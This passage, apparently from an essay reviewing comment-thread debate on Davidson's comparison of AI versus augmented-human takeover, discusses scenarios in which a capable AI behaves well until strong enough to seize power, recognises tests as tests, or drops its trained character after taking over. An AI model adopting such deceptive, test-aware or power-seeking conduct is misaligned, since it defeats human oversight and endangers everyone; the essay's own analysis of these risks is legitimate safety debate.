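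Another commenter doubted that we can learn anything about a very capable AI from its good behaviour. Whatever its goals, such an AI would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to take over, so training would reward a kind AI and a cunning one equally. The success of the difficult-advice examples is some evidence against this for present models, which seem to have learned more than how to pass one test. But it can't show what a model would do if it could recognise every test as a test.

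A related objection is that Claude is a fictional character, and that whatever plays the character might drop it after taking over. A defender of Davidson replied that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. This is reasonable for situations like those in which people have observed the model. But a third commenter noted that ruling the world isn't one of them. Nobody can check in advance whether the model would stay in character then.

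The commenters also disagreed about extinction. One argued that hardly any competent human wants everyone dead, while an AI with unintended goals might easily kill everyone in pursuing them. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's help, and this commenter suggested that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred. The first commenter thought even this would be much better than extinction, because the survivors might one day build a better society.

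### A ruler who is also augmented

Several replies assume that a human ruler would have ordinary human limits. One commenter wrote that a human is probably scarier than an AI with the same power, and that AI is the greater danger only because biology does not limit its power. Augmentation would remove that limit on humans, so a fast emulation of someone with strong dark traits would be the case this commenter thought was worse.

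Most of Davidson's points against the human therefore apply to an augmented human too. She would keep the selfishness that evolution rewarded and could still be vengeful or cruel. If people with dark traits are more likely to seek augmentation, the selection he describes would happen twice, once when she chose to be augmented and again when she chose to seize power. He also remarks that humans make stupid mistakes, but a more intelligent ruler would make fewer of them. That would help everyone if she meant well and make her harder to overthrow if she didn't.

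Davidson also suggests that powerful people are often cruel because cruelty is useful to them, so a ruler with perfect security and endless wealth might treat people better. This may be true of someone who mainly wanted to be safe or rich, but is less likely for the tax lawyer, who wants status more than wealth.

The main point in the human's favour is that human values vary less than an AI's might, but this applies only if augmentation leaves those values unchanged. It should hold for someone whose implant only reads signals. An emulation that had edited itself for years might have values as uncertain as an AI's, without the better average that Davidson expects from careful training. If such emulations' values had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and values alone decided who seized power, about a quarter would seize it. The average score of those that did would be −3.8, slightly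 worse than the AI's −3.6. One commenter raised this possibility by asking what Elon Musk would want if he used Neuralink and Grok, his company's AI model, to make himself emperor of space. The commenter thought the answer might be good, bad or "just alien and weird".

Saved copies would give an emulation some of the advantages that Davidson claims for AI. But its makers would start with a complete person, who might object to being corrected, instead of shaping a character during training.

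Other commenters thought people could recover more easily from a human takeover than from an AI takeover, because a human dictator sleeps, can change her mind and eventually dies. Someone objected that she would ask her AI how to stay in power forever. An emulation could already avoid death by keeping saved copies of itself. A ruler with a memory implant or a gene for intelligence would still grow old, and her successor might be kinder.

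One commenter also hoped that a dictator would mostly harm only the people near her. Few tyrants care much about what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might be fairly pleasant. Another replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would take those galaxies' resources for herself. Even without that motive, an emulation could send a copy of itself to govern each galaxy.

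The hope that a human ruler would at least keep other humans alive also depends on her needing them. One commenter argued that most of what people want, beyond physical comfort, involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. Another expected AIs to become funnier and more attractive company than humans, so that a dictator might be happy to replace us. An augmented ruler who still thought like an ordinary person would probably go on wanting human admirers, though she might keep some people alive only to frighten them.
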